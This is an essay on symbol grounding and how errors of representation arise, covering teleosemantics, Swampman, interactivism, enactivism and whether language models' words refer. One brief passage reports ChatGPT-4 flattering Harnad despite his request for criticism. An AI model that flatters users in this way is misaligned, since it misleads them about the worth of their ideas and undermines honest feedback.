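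Nobody has to label the mushrooms for the forager, because toadstools make him ill, and they would still make him ill if someone shipped him to Panama. Dennett's coin machine differs because its correct answers became mistakes when it moved to Panama, where its users wanted it to accept a different coin. What counts as a mistake for the forager depends on how food affects his body, and nobody can change that by wanting something else from him.

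Harnad has to assume that the forager needs food and minds being ill. He wrote that the forager "clearly" means to eat what he takes to be edible, but nothing in Harnad's networks explains why the forager would want to. A network in a laboratory could receive the same training signals, say 1 for nourishment and 0 for illness, without ever being hungry or ill. In Cangelosi and Harnad's simulated mushroom world, the researchers decided which mushrooms the foragers should eat, and no forager could actually become ill.

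Because the poison in the example is mild, the forager can survive his mistakes and notice them. Suppose instead that a toadstool tastes good, causes no symptoms and shortens his life by ten years. By Harnad's description he is still wrong to eat it, but he will never find out, and his networks will never adjust. The standard for error could therefore be either the harm itself or the forager's discovery that something has gone wrong, and theories of error differ over which to use.

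### What a symbol is for

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske looked for the standard in biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but biologists say its function is to pump. The usual explanation is that pumping, unlike thumping, helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. If some brain states have functions in the same sense, they can go wrong without anyone to judge them.

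Dretske began with natural signs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as it never rings otherwise. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. Indication in this strict sense can't be false, but Dretske proposed that a representation can be, because it has the *function* of indicating something and may fail to perform it.

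The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty he saw in the case of certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that point towards magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is less oxygen. But they may only have the function of indicating the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Natural selection favoured magnets that indicated both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

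In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing before its states can definitely stand for that thing. Such a creature's symbol for food can't stand for just a smell or a colour, because the creature can always learn another sign of food. But this general requirement would mean that inborn senses never misrepresent anything, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it.

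Millikan's answer was to look at what *uses* the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only when there is danger, so the slap means danger. The slap needn't be reliable, as long as it coincided with danger often enough in the past for the response to be worth having. A frog's eye sends a signal that makes the frog shoot out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. This has fed frogs only when the thing was food, so Millikan holds that the signal means frog food. For the bacteria, the magnets stand for the direction of less oxygen, since swimming helps them only when it takes them that way. On her view, HORSE can mean horses even if cows often set it off, provided that it has helped its users because horses were there.

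The philosopher Karen Neander objected that a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value. She thinks scientists who study frog vision should take the signal to stand for something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a pellet that someone has rolled past it, the frog is mistaken on Millikan's reading but not on Neander's.

Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means that there are fewer snorf in this direction. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. The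 case suggests that what made a state useful can differ widely from anything the animal could be said to know.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to function-based theories comes from a story that Donald Davidson told for another purpose in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy greets his friends in English, moves into his house and writes philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

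Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, since he never met them, and means nothing by "house", since he never learned the word. Davidson's reasons concerned how people learn words, and he added in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history. A theory that derives meaning from natural selection goes further. It implies that, because Swampman has no ancestors, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping and none of his brain states can be true or false, so he isn't right even if he says "there's a cat on the mat" while looking at one.

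Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old Tercel, exact except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything, but we are tempted to say it is. If intuition misleads us about the gauge, it may also mislead us about Swampman. Millikan and Neander compared their theory to the chemistry of water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, and in the same way Swampman would only seem to have thoughts.

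The comparison with water is weaker than it looks. Water's composition explains why it boils and freezes as it does, but Davidson's ancestry doesn't explain what his brain does from one moment to the next. Swampman's brain would do the same without that ancestry. Swampman would also pass every test that Harnad proposed, even if the tests lasted a lifetime. If grounding depends on what a system can do now, his symbols are grounded from his first minute.

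A defender of functions can answer that error is different from grounding. To tell that a heart is defective, we need to know what hearts are for as well as what this one does. That is a fair point about hearts, but if Swampman reaches for a cup that turns out to be a painting of one, he will stop, look again and correct himself, and it is hard to believe that he had nothing to correct.

### Errors the agent can find for itself

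Swampman's second look at the cup suggests another standard, which the agent can apply itself. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) gives an overview of a theory of this kind. It starts from a criticism of the usual view that mental representations are something like a code. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for someone who already knows the letter. Codes let people replace one representation with another, but some representations must not stand in for earlier ones. Calling these codes too doesn't help, because nobody is there to know what they stand for.

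Bickhard calls this the "empty symbol problem". A symbol's content is what tells someone who understands it what it represents, so ordinary symbols have no content in themselves. The problem is close to Harnad's, but Bickhard's criticism also applies to Harnad's detectors. An observer can see that HORSE appears when a horse is in front of the camera, but the system has only HORSE. To check that symbol against the horse, the system would need some other access to the horse, and the result would be one more state to check. So a system whose states merely correspond to things could never discover that one of those states was wrong.

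Bickhard proposes instead that a representation is an anticipation of how an interaction will go. On this view, a frog that sees something small and dark anticipates that it can flick its tongue and swallow. If it flicks and there is nothing to swallow, the anticipation was false, and the frog's own state registers the failure, so nobody has to compare the inside of the frog with the world. He also argues that an agent can learn from its mistakes only if it can detect them, because an error that makes no difference to the agent can't guide a correction.

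This gives a plausible account of why taking a cow for a horse at night is an error. For a rider, a horse is something she can saddle and steer, and that speeds up when she presses with her heels. If she carries a saddle across a dark field to what she thinks is a horse and finds horns, her anticipations fail one after another. They would not have failed with a horse, so she was mistaken by her own standard.

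Bickhard still has to explain how facts about a process could give rise to a standard. David Hume famously denied that any claim about what *ought* to be follows from claims about what *is*. On the usual reading of his argument, any new word in the conclusion must be defined in terms already in the premises. If the premises state only facts, the conclusion will too once we replace the new word with its definition.

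Bickhard replies that some definitions don't allow such a replacement. The mathematician David Hilbert defined the basic terms of geometry through axioms that relate them to one another. No phrase can replace "point", because the axioms define it only together with "line" and the other terms. Bickhard concludes that Hume's argument is unsound. This removes one reason to think that standards can't arise from facts, but it doesn't show that they do.

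Bickhard bases this on a difference between two kinds of stability. An atom lasts until something hits it hard enough, whereas a candle flame lasts only as long as it keeps drawing in air and melting more wax. Whatever helps keep a process like the flame going is useful *to that process*, and Bickhard calls this usefulness a function. Functions in this sense need neither a designer nor a history of selection, so Swampman's heart has one as soon as it starts to beat.

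The weakness of the theory is that it is easy to build a system that detects its own failed predictions. The Q-learning rule described earlier corrects its own wrong estimates in a few lines of code. If detecting a failed prediction were enough for representation, a very short program would have representations. Bickhard can answer that the program doesn't maintain itself, so its predictions have no function for it. But then anticipation isn't sufficient for representation, and the theory depends heavily on what self-maintenance adds.

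His standard also misses errors that an agent can't notice. The toadstool that shortens the forager's life tastes good and fills his stomach, so it fulfils every anticipation he has. On a function-based theory, he is still wrong about it.

### Something to lose

Enactivists hold that self-maintenance matters most and that having a mind grows out of being alive. A living cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals the cell needs to go on making it. If the cell stops making the membrane, it dies. Some surroundings are therefore good for the cell and others bad, whatever an observer thinks and however the cell came to exist. Müller reports that Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues applied this idea to robots like those of Steels and held that none of them has desires, or any states that are about things, because none has a life it could lose.

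This view explains what the laboratory network was missing. Receiving a 0 for illness changed its weights but left it no worse off. The view also explains why the forager's standard can't change when he moves to Panama.

However, an organism can have a stake in something without having any thoughts about it. An oak is harmed by drought, but nothing in the oak is false when the rain doesn't come. Müller grants plants goals but no meanings, so on his view having a life to maintain is at most part of what meaning requires.

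Bodily self-maintenance may not even be necessary for understanding. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed can follow a novel while machines do the work of those organs. An enactivist can say that the rest of her body still maintains itself. But her understanding of the novel doesn't shrink each time a machine takes over from an organ, so it would be at least a little surprising if it vanished when a machine took over from the last one.

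As in his objection to the Z condition, Müller requires only that the agent have goals, not that it have a life. He adds that even a system of meaningless symbols seems to need a standard, since some strings are well formed and others aren't. In the toy system of X's and O's, suppose the person with the pencil rubs out an X where the card says to rub out an O. This is a mistake only because the card sets the rules. A machine that did the same would only be doing what its parts made it do, and someone would have to decide that the card, rather than the machine's behaviour, shows which system it is running.

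If Müller is right, the grounding problem can't arise for a system without goals, because such a system has no symbols to misapply. He doesn't say exactly what makes a goal the system's own. The system need not have chosen it, since nobody chooses to feel hunger. The move to Panama suggests a better test, which is whether someone outside the system can turn its successes into failures just by wanting something different.

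### A thermostat, a bacterium, a robot and a person

The accounts of Millikan, Dretske, Bickhard and the enactivists agree about most people but disagree about simpler systems. The table applies them to four cases, only some of which their proponents discuss. The robot in the table is the one that learned to roll onto its charger because a programmer rewarded it.

| | Does it have states with the function of standing for something? | Can it find its own anticipations false? | Does it maintain itself, with something to lose? |
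|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but its makers supplied the function | No | No |
| Magnetic bacterium | Yes for Millikan; Dretske had doubts | No, if the magnets are its only guide | Yes |
| Robot trained by reward | Probably, if training can create functions | Yes, but nothing depends on it for the robot | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the furnace goes off while the room is still cold. Millikan defines functions broadly enough to include those of tools, customs and words, so on her account the thermostat can go wrong. But its function depends on what people made it for, and if its owner decided to use it as a candle alarm, the same response would be correct. The thermostat therefore fails the Panama test, and its errors, like its meanings, derive from people's purposes.

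The bacterium passes this test, because oxygen is bad for it whatever an observer thinks. Millikan's and Bickhard's theories still disagree about the bar magnet case. Millikan can say that the bacterium's internal magnets misled it. On Bickhard's theory, the bacterium made no error of its own, because it could not detect that anything was wrong before it died. Other bacteria do slightly better, because they keep swimming while the concentration of sugar rises and change direction when it falls, which is at least a response to things going badly.

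The robot is the hardest case. Dretske thought that learning can create functions, and Stich explains how. An inner state indicates some feature of the world but at first has no effect on what the animal does. Through conditioning, the state comes to cause a movement *because* it indicates that feature. From then on, its function is to indicate the feature, and it can misrepresent. The robot's learning fits this description closely. One of its internal states came to cause rolling because it indicated the charger. If the robot now rolls up to a white box of the same size, the state misrepresents the box, even if nobody is in the house.

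Taddeo and Floridi would object, as they did to CLARION, that the programmer chose the reward. The function theorists' own rules give this objection some support, because a function that depends on someone's intentions can't explain where meaning comes from. But people also train dogs on purpose, and we don't conclude that the dog's expectation of a biscuit belongs to the trainer. The better objection is that the dog liked biscuits before it was trained, whereas the robot had no use for a reward of 10 until the programmer wrote the rule that made it count.

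Whether this matters depends partly on what happens after training. If the programmer switches off learning, the robot keeps its habits, and a new owner who wants it to stay away from the charger can call every successful trip a failure. Nothing in the robot contradicts her. If learning stays on, the robot goes on correcting itself by its own count of rewards, whatever the new owner would like. To change the standard she has to change the robot, which she did not have to do with the coin machine. By the Panama test, the robot then has a goal of its own, though a very thin one. (The same question arises for any functions that language models acquire in training.)

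An engineer could try to give the robot more to lose by making it stop for good if its battery runs flat. An enactivist might still not accept this as enough, since the robot doesn't build or repair its own body. But the added risk wouldn't change which objects the robot's symbol for the charger applies to. Applying that symbol to the white box would be the same mistake whether the robot recovered from it or stopped for good. Having something to lose may explain why an agent cares about its errors, but it doesn't by itself determine what the errors are about.

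All the theories also have difficulty explaining thoughts that are far from survival or action. It is fairly clear how a creature could be wrong about food, but much less clear which function, anticipation or need makes someone wrong about a prime number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory compatible with natural science yet clearly explains how people think about democracy or quarks. Harnad proposed building such words out of simpler ones by description. Only the simplest symbols would then need a standard of error from the agent's own life.

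## Language models and the robots they control

Harnad's learner of Chinese had only a dictionary, but Harnad added in a note that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature, its computer programs, and anything else that people can put into symbols. Nobody could try this in 1990, but developers have since done something very like it by training large language models, which start with no language and learn from an enormous amount of text.

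*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model learns from text. A program splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network uses the vectors of the tokens so far to estimate how likely each possible next token is. The training program compares this estimate with the token that actually came next, then changes the network's weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. After many repetitions, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors for "horse" and "pony" end up close together because people write similar things about both animals.

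Language models that began by learning from text alone now translate, explain jokes, write programs and pass for people in conversation. Their success shows that Harnad was wrong if he meant that nobody could learn to *use* Chinese from text alone, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could learn what the words refer to that way. The claim about reference fits his note better, since he was asking how a learner could ever get from symbols to anything else. In the same paper he discussed a computer that answers in perfect Chinese for a lifetime without understanding it.

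Even so, the remark is somewhat less persuasive than it was. It is easy to agree with while mistakenly picturing a learner who turns pages for years and makes no progress.

### Absurd mistakes

Harnad also expected programs with ungrounded knowledge to keep making absurd mistakes. In his example, a program lost track of a telephone once its user had left the room. This is a case of the frame problem, which AI researchers usually define as the problem of specifying formally what changes and what stays the same when something happens. Harnad thought this definition too optimistic. He saw the frame problem as a symptom of ungrounded knowledge, which leaves the programmer to guess a practically endless number of contingencies that nobody has thought of yet.

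Current models have no trouble with the telephone example, though nobody wrote them a rule about telephones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave 13 models a more elaborate task. Each model had to act as a city guide and say which of ten things going on in the city mattered for a walk to the library. These included mimosa in bloom, a broken-down car and an apartment building about to collapse. Then a path near the café closed, and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. Oka ran each model five times and scored it out of ten on each of six criteria. Several commercial models, such as those behind ChatGPT, scored high consistently. The open models, none with more than about four billion weights, had more uneven scores.

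The test is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the prompt already described the city in ten sentences. A robot in the street would have to detect the crumbling building before it could avoid it. Oka also tested symbol grounding by asking the models to make up a story about an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. But klubens don't exist, so no model had to identify one, and a completely ungrounded model could get full marks.

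A second prediction has held up no better. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages by underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought the castaways would detect the octopus when one of them asked a new practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice the change, leaving only the question of whether the octopus's messages mean anything.

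This is a problem for Harnad, who denies that language models are grounded. If ungrounded knowledge always breaks down into absurdities, then a system that doesn't break down is grounded. He could say that the absurdities are still to come. Models still produce confident falsehoods, but inventing a court case is a different kind of error from claiming that a telephone vanishes when nobody is in the room. In his recent work, Harnad accepts that the models perform well and tries to explain how they do it without grounding.

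### Harnad's explanation

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) set out this explanation in a long conversation with ChatGPT-4, which he held to prepare for a talk at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He wrote that anyone honest would admit to being surprised by what the program can do, but he still held that it had no grounding at all.

His reason is that a learner must already be grounded to learn from a description, even if the teacher isn't. The mushroom picker who learned about toadstools from a friend could now learn about them from a chatbot's description, because the picker has already seen red, white and spots. The chatbot hasn't seen them, but it doesn't need to, any more than a dictionary does. A model that has never connected any word with the world can't ground a new one through a description, however much text it has.

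Harnad then lists nine features of language and learning that might explain the models' success, and calls them hunches. One of the more straightforward ones is that grammar excludes most strings of words, and a model can pick up its rules from text that follows them. Another draws on Noam Chomsky's suggestion that some sentence structures occur in no language because nobody can think the corresponding thoughts. If so, everything people write stays within the limits of human thought, and a model trained on it mostly will too. Harnad also considers what happens when a network learns to sort things into categories, which makes it represent members of the same category as more alike. He wonders whether the same effect occurs for categories that a network knows only from descriptions.

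One hunch is that the overall pattern of what people say and don't say, across billions of sentences, may in some way resemble what they are talking about, even though single words and sentences don't. The word "cat" doesn't look like a cat, and "The cat is on the mat" doesn't look like a cat on a mat. No person could read enough to notice the overall pattern, but a language model might detect it.

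Harnad thinks all these constraints only narrow down what a model will say, without connecting its words to anything but other words. That is hard to reconcile with the hunch about resemblance, because if the pattern of human text resembles the world, a model that has learned the pattern has learned something about the world. Harnad can answer that resemblance isn't grounding, since the image in a camera resembles a horse without meaning one. But he would then concede that text carries a good deal of information about things outside it, which some of his opponents take as their starting point.

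### Text that people have already grounded

Luciano Floridi, who had helped formulate the demand that an agent receive no meanings in advance, returned to the subject in December 2025. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that the models get round the grounding problem, without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. The paper compares two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world.

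Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. She can consult what people have written and interpret it. *P*_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in this way. Or she can type a prompt, and the model produces a string of tokens, which she interprets. *P*_AI(*h*) is the set of claims she gets from that. The model's answer is sound if

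*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*),

which means that she could have drawn every one of its claims from the sources. A claim that belongs to the first set but not the second is a hallucination. By this definition a hallucination can be true by luck, and a model that repeats an error from a respected source isn't hallucinating.

The definition also shows why vague prompts are a problem. If two people type "Tell me about Paris", one meaning the city in France and the other the city in Texas, the model receives the same tokens from both. The only claims sure to be sound are those in *P*_human(*h*) for both people, which include little more than that Paris is a city. In general, the safe answers to a prompt are the intersection of these sets over all the situations that could lead someone to type it.

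In this scheme, the user takes the last step, from the string to a claim about the world. The scheme also connects people directly to the world through experience, and the model has no such connection. This shows clearly where people come in, but it doesn't prove that they have to, because Floridi and his co-authors define the last step as the user's interpretation. Someone who thinks that a model's internal states are themselves about Paris would draw the diagram differently.

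Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, replied within days. He agreed that the models depend on text from grounded people, but objected to the idea that they circumvent the problem, writing that they are cheating with "a superhuman database of crib notes". He also thought the arrow for experience was too weak a version of grounding, which requires being able to do things with what words refer to, not just receive input from them.

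The charge that language models cheat by training on billions of sentences is fair if the Turing test is meant to show how people manage to use language, because no child reads that much. But the charge doesn't settle whether a model's words are about anything, since a student who cheats in a geography exam is still writing about rivers.

### Training as a source of function

Coelho Mollo and Millière think some models' internal states really are about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: connecting a word with what it refers to, with sensory or motor states in the same system, with other words, with what a conversation partner understands by it, or with facts in a database. They think only the first answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

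They therefore reject Harnad's own solution as incomplete. His scheme connects the name HORSE to an internal copy of a horse's image. That links one internal state to another, and something still has to make the copy stand for the horse. Harnad had answered in 1990 that the link between the copy and the horse is just cause and effect. But causes alone don't explain error, as the example of the cow on a dark night showed.

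A later summary, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, sets two conditions for grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state *because* it carried that information. The second condition comes from the theories of function that Millikan and Dretske developed for animals.

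Text can satisfy the first condition because people write about a world they live in. They describe uranium as heavy because somebody weighed it. Most people also know about uranium only through a chain of books and teachers but, unlike a text-only model, they don't depend on such chains for everything they know.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose a model sometimes gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and sometimes Sydney. Raters prefer Canberra, so training strengthens the internal states that led to that answer, and it keeps them because they match a fact about Australia. If one of these states later contributes to a wrong answer, that is an error, whether or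 not a user notices, because the state has failed to do what training selected it for.

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid claiming that such a model understands anything. *Understanding AI* (2024), by contrast, treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal aspects, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

The argument from fine-tuning faces a difficulty because raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that led the model to answer "Sydney". Perhaps, then, the function of these states is to match the raters' opinions. A rater's opinion comes between the fact and the model, much as the pattern on the retina comes between a horse and the symbol for it.

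In Harnad's conversation with ChatGPT-4, the program kept praising his insight, although he had asked it at the start for criticism instead of flattery. He blamed its developers, who he thought had trained it not to drive away paying customers. If training favoured the word "insightful" because users liked to hear it, it did so whether or not a remark was insightful. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this and say that training connects some of a model's words with facts and others only with what pleases people. Researchers would then have to find out which words are connected with facts.

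They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, without any raters. Researchers have trained models only to predict legal moves in a board game and found internal states that encode the position on the board and affect which moves the models predict. But a complete list of moves determines where every piece is, while even a library of sentences about cats doesn't determine where any particular cat is now.

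### Words borrowed from a community

Other philosophers think a model's words can refer to things without any such history of selection, because the words already belong to a public language. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference. Kripke made a similar point about names. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the man who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. Although they are wrong about Peano, they are still talking about him, because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who knew him.

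In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) recounts how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models. They argued in 2024 that a model's input consists of words with a history of being used to refer to things, not bare strings of characters. If Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognise one, a model's inability to recognise elms doesn't show that its word "elm" fails to refer. The philosopher Steffen Koch has since argued that models can inherit the reference of names and some other words from their training text. On this view, even the octopus might be sending messages about coconuts, since it learned the word from people who use it to refer to them.

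This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a speaker must have perceived what a word refers to. But Putnam could recognise many other things and knew that an elm was a tree, whereas a model without senses relies on other people for what all its words refer to. Kripke also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is controversial whether a model intends anything.

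The larger problem is that the argument may answer a different question from Harnad's. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia also refers to Peano through the same chain of speakers, yet the encyclopedia is the standard example of something with only derived meaning. If a model's words refer in the way that printed words do, Harnad has no reason to disagree.

Rhee thinks the chain of speakers explains too little about the model itself. It connects "Paris" with a city, but it doesn't explain how a model keeps the Paris in France apart from the one in Texas as a conversation goes on. He argues that training turns the patterns in people's use of a word into numerical relations between vectors, and that this gives models a derivative kind of reference. Researchers can test whether those relations also match the world that people perceive.

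### Matching words to pictures without a teacher

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews experiments that compare networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and pictures. Researchers compare the distances between vectors because the numbers in a single vector have no meaning by themselves. If we train the same network twice from different random starting points, "cat" gets a different vector each time, but its distances from the other words stay much the same.

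Suppose we have a text network's vectors for three words and a vision network's vectors for three kinds of picture, labeled only P, Q and R.

| Words | Distance | Pictures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | P and Q | 8 |
| cat and truck | 7 | P and R | 7 |
| dog and truck | 8 | Q and R | 2 |

The pair 8 apart must be the dog and the truck, so these are P and Q in some order. The pair 7 apart must be the cat and the truck, so these are P and R. The truck and P are both in each pair, so P is the truck, Q is the dog and R is the cat. We have worked this out without being told what any of the pictures shows. Real distances never agree exactly, so a program looks for the matching that makes them disagree least. There are only 6 ways to match three words with three pictures, but 3,628,800 ways to match ten with ten.

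According to Ramidi and Scharp, Schnaus and colleagues did this with real vision and language models and no paired examples. In a test with ten categories, few enough for a computer to check every possible matching, they got up to 100 per cent of the matches right. They then used the method to label pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

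Aho and colleagues used the same idea to study how a child might connect new words with things. Their simulated learner started with some words already paired with their pictures. It then received two new words and two new pictures, and chose the pairing that best matched the new words' similarities to the earlier words with the new pictures' similarities to the earlier pictures. With about 21 starting concepts it was right about 80 per cent of the time, and with 83 about 90 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The learner did better if it had acquired its first concepts in the order children usually do.

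Once the learner had connected a few words to pictures, it could often find the right picture for a new word from that word's place among the other words. This suggests a way of learning that Harnad's scheme leaves out, since the learner had neither trial and error with the thing itself nor a description of it.

In a third study, Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects and came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, a model that also processes images. The researchers reduced each group's judgments to a space of 66 dimensions and found that the models' spaces strongly resembled the human one. This is less surprising than the matching of words to pictures, because a model trained on what people write about objects should be able to reproduce what people think of them. The word "alignment"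 can also describe very weak agreement. He and colleagues compared similarities between words in two older text models with similarities in people's brain activity as they listened to stories, and found average correlations of 0.057 and 0.086, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The matching experiments change what we should think about Harnad's library. Someone with the whole of Chinese literature and a large collection of unlabelled photographs might work out what many of the words refer to, with no teacher and no first language. The photographs are essential, because a model with only text has nothing to match its words against. In these experiments, the researchers had both sets of vectors and ran the program that compared them.

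A match in structure also can't distinguish two things that have the same structure, which is why the toy system of X's and O's had two readings. If the cat and the dog in the table were equally far from the truck, we could swap them without making the fit worse. A rich enough pattern may leave only one good match. Even then, Harnad can repeat his reply to Christiansen and Chater that somebody still has to make the interpretation.

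Ramidi and Scharp are intrigued by the possibility that meaning has a relational structure that stays the same across text, images, sounds and brain activity. They connect this with the grounding problem and with theories of what makes anything a representation. They reject the more ambitious claim that the networks are converging on a fundamental level of reality, like Plato's forms. The shared structure could come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so some of the match may reflect what people find worth recording.

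### Authors, raters and users

A reader named Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, objected that meaning still comes from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the training goals and interpret the results. These groups play different roles, and it helps to ask what would change if each one left.

A trained language model needs no further input from the people who wrote its training text, and it would produce the same sentences if they had all died. Those writers are like a parent who teaches a child the word "cat", except that the child also sees cats, while a text-only model relies entirely on what the writers saw.

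The raters have also left by the time anyone uses the model, but they decided which answers counted as successes, as the programmer did for the robot that learned to find its charger. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, compared fine-tuning with the way engineers adjust an automatic controller, such as one that keeps a boiler at a steady temperature. The controller's internal states also persist because they lead to successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière must either explain why only the language model's states represent something, or accept that the controller's do too, in a very small way. Developers can replace some raters with automatic checks, such as running a model's code against a set of tests. People then choose the tests instead of judging each answer.

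Without a robot, only the user connects a language model's words to things in the world. If a text-only model writes that the cat is on the windowsill and nobody reads it, the sentence has no effect on anything to do with the cat. Suppose a program replaces every word with a number before the text reaches the user. She might eventually decipher it as a cryptologist would, using what she already knows. But she couldn't get clues from watching the model act, as she could from watching a robot roll up to a cat when it produced 4417.

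Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a model's internal state is about cats because of its history, whatever happens to the output. Harnad cares about what a system can do with cats without help. A text-only model can't do anything with them, so by his condition it still needs an interpreter. Both views could be right, because they set different conditions.

Suppose developers connect a model to a thermometer and a building's boiler. The model reads the thermometer every ten minutes and turns on the boiler whenever the reading is too low. The connection between "16 degrees" and a cold building no longer depends on anyone reading the text, even though engineers installed the thermometer and the switch. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, one of its parts, or the whole system. For the link that Harnad cares about, it has to be the whole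 system, since the model without the thermometer only produces text.

### Adding a camera and a body

In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) describe two attempts to avoid the grounding problem. Vision-language models link language with images, and vision-language-action models also control a robot.

Developers can train a vision-language model on a huge collection of pictures with captions. It learns to tell whether a caption belongs to a picture, and it gives similar vectors to pictures and captions with related content. It can then produce "cat" when given a picture of a cat, without a user having to recognise the animal first. The people who wrote the captions acted as teachers, like the owner with her labelled pictures, and aren't needed after training.

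Harnad doesn't think this is enough. In his reply to Floridi and colleagues, he insisted that grounding requires movement as well as senses, because a learner has to find out by trial and error how to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. In *Language Writ Large* he discusses Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear but learned language through touch and could handle objects normally. Her case shows that people can learn language without sight and hearing, but not that they need action to do so. A better test would be someone who has seen and heard normally but has been almost completely paralysed from birth. Children with very severe paralysis can learn to understand speech, though most can at least move their eyes.

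Coelho Mollo and Millière have a different reason for doubting that images are enough. Training may have selected a model's states only for tracking patterns in pixels, not the things in the pictures. They hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for words to refer. If a language model sends commands to a separate program that drives a robot's wheels, the wheels' movement doesn't by itself make the model's words refer to anything new.

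They take a more favourable view of some newer vision-language-action models, including Gemini Robotics from Google and the π-series from a company called Physical Intelligence. The training data combine images, language, readings of the robot's own posture, recorded movements and task descriptions. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose movements that produce the right result. Suppose someone tells such a robot to put the mug in the sink. If the word "mug" leads it to the mug and not to the bowl next to it, the robot's own camera and arm connect the word to the object.

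Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, had expected something like this. After Harnad's talk there, Bengio said that language models had "another kind" of understanding, and that developers could extend the same methods to sensing and eventually to movement. Harnad disagreed. He thought that grounding has to start with the senses and work upwards, so giving a language model a camera, wheels and arms was the wrong way round.

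Harnad asked what would happen to the word "cat" in a machine that combines a language model with a robot. The language model has text that describes a cat as a small felid, and the robot has learned to recognise and pick up cats. Harnad saw no way to merge the robot's grounded vocabulary with the language model's much larger ungrounded one. He thought the robot could at most use the language model as a reference book, looking up descriptions whose words it had already grounded.

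This objection is strong against a machine made of two separate parts, but it applies less clearly to one network that learns from words, images and movements together. The small networks that Harnad and his colleagues taught to recognise a zebra already handled names and images together. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly stress that in the newer robots, vision and posture are not just extra inputs added to a finished language model.

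It is also unclear why the order of learning should matter so much. An English child can learn a French song by heart before knowing any French. If she later learns what the words refer to, she can understand the song without relearning it. Likewise, a robot that learned from text first might be able to use a stored description of zebras once it had learned to recognise horses and stripes. Harnad allows the robot to look up this description in a book, so he needs to explain why it couldn't use one already in its memory.

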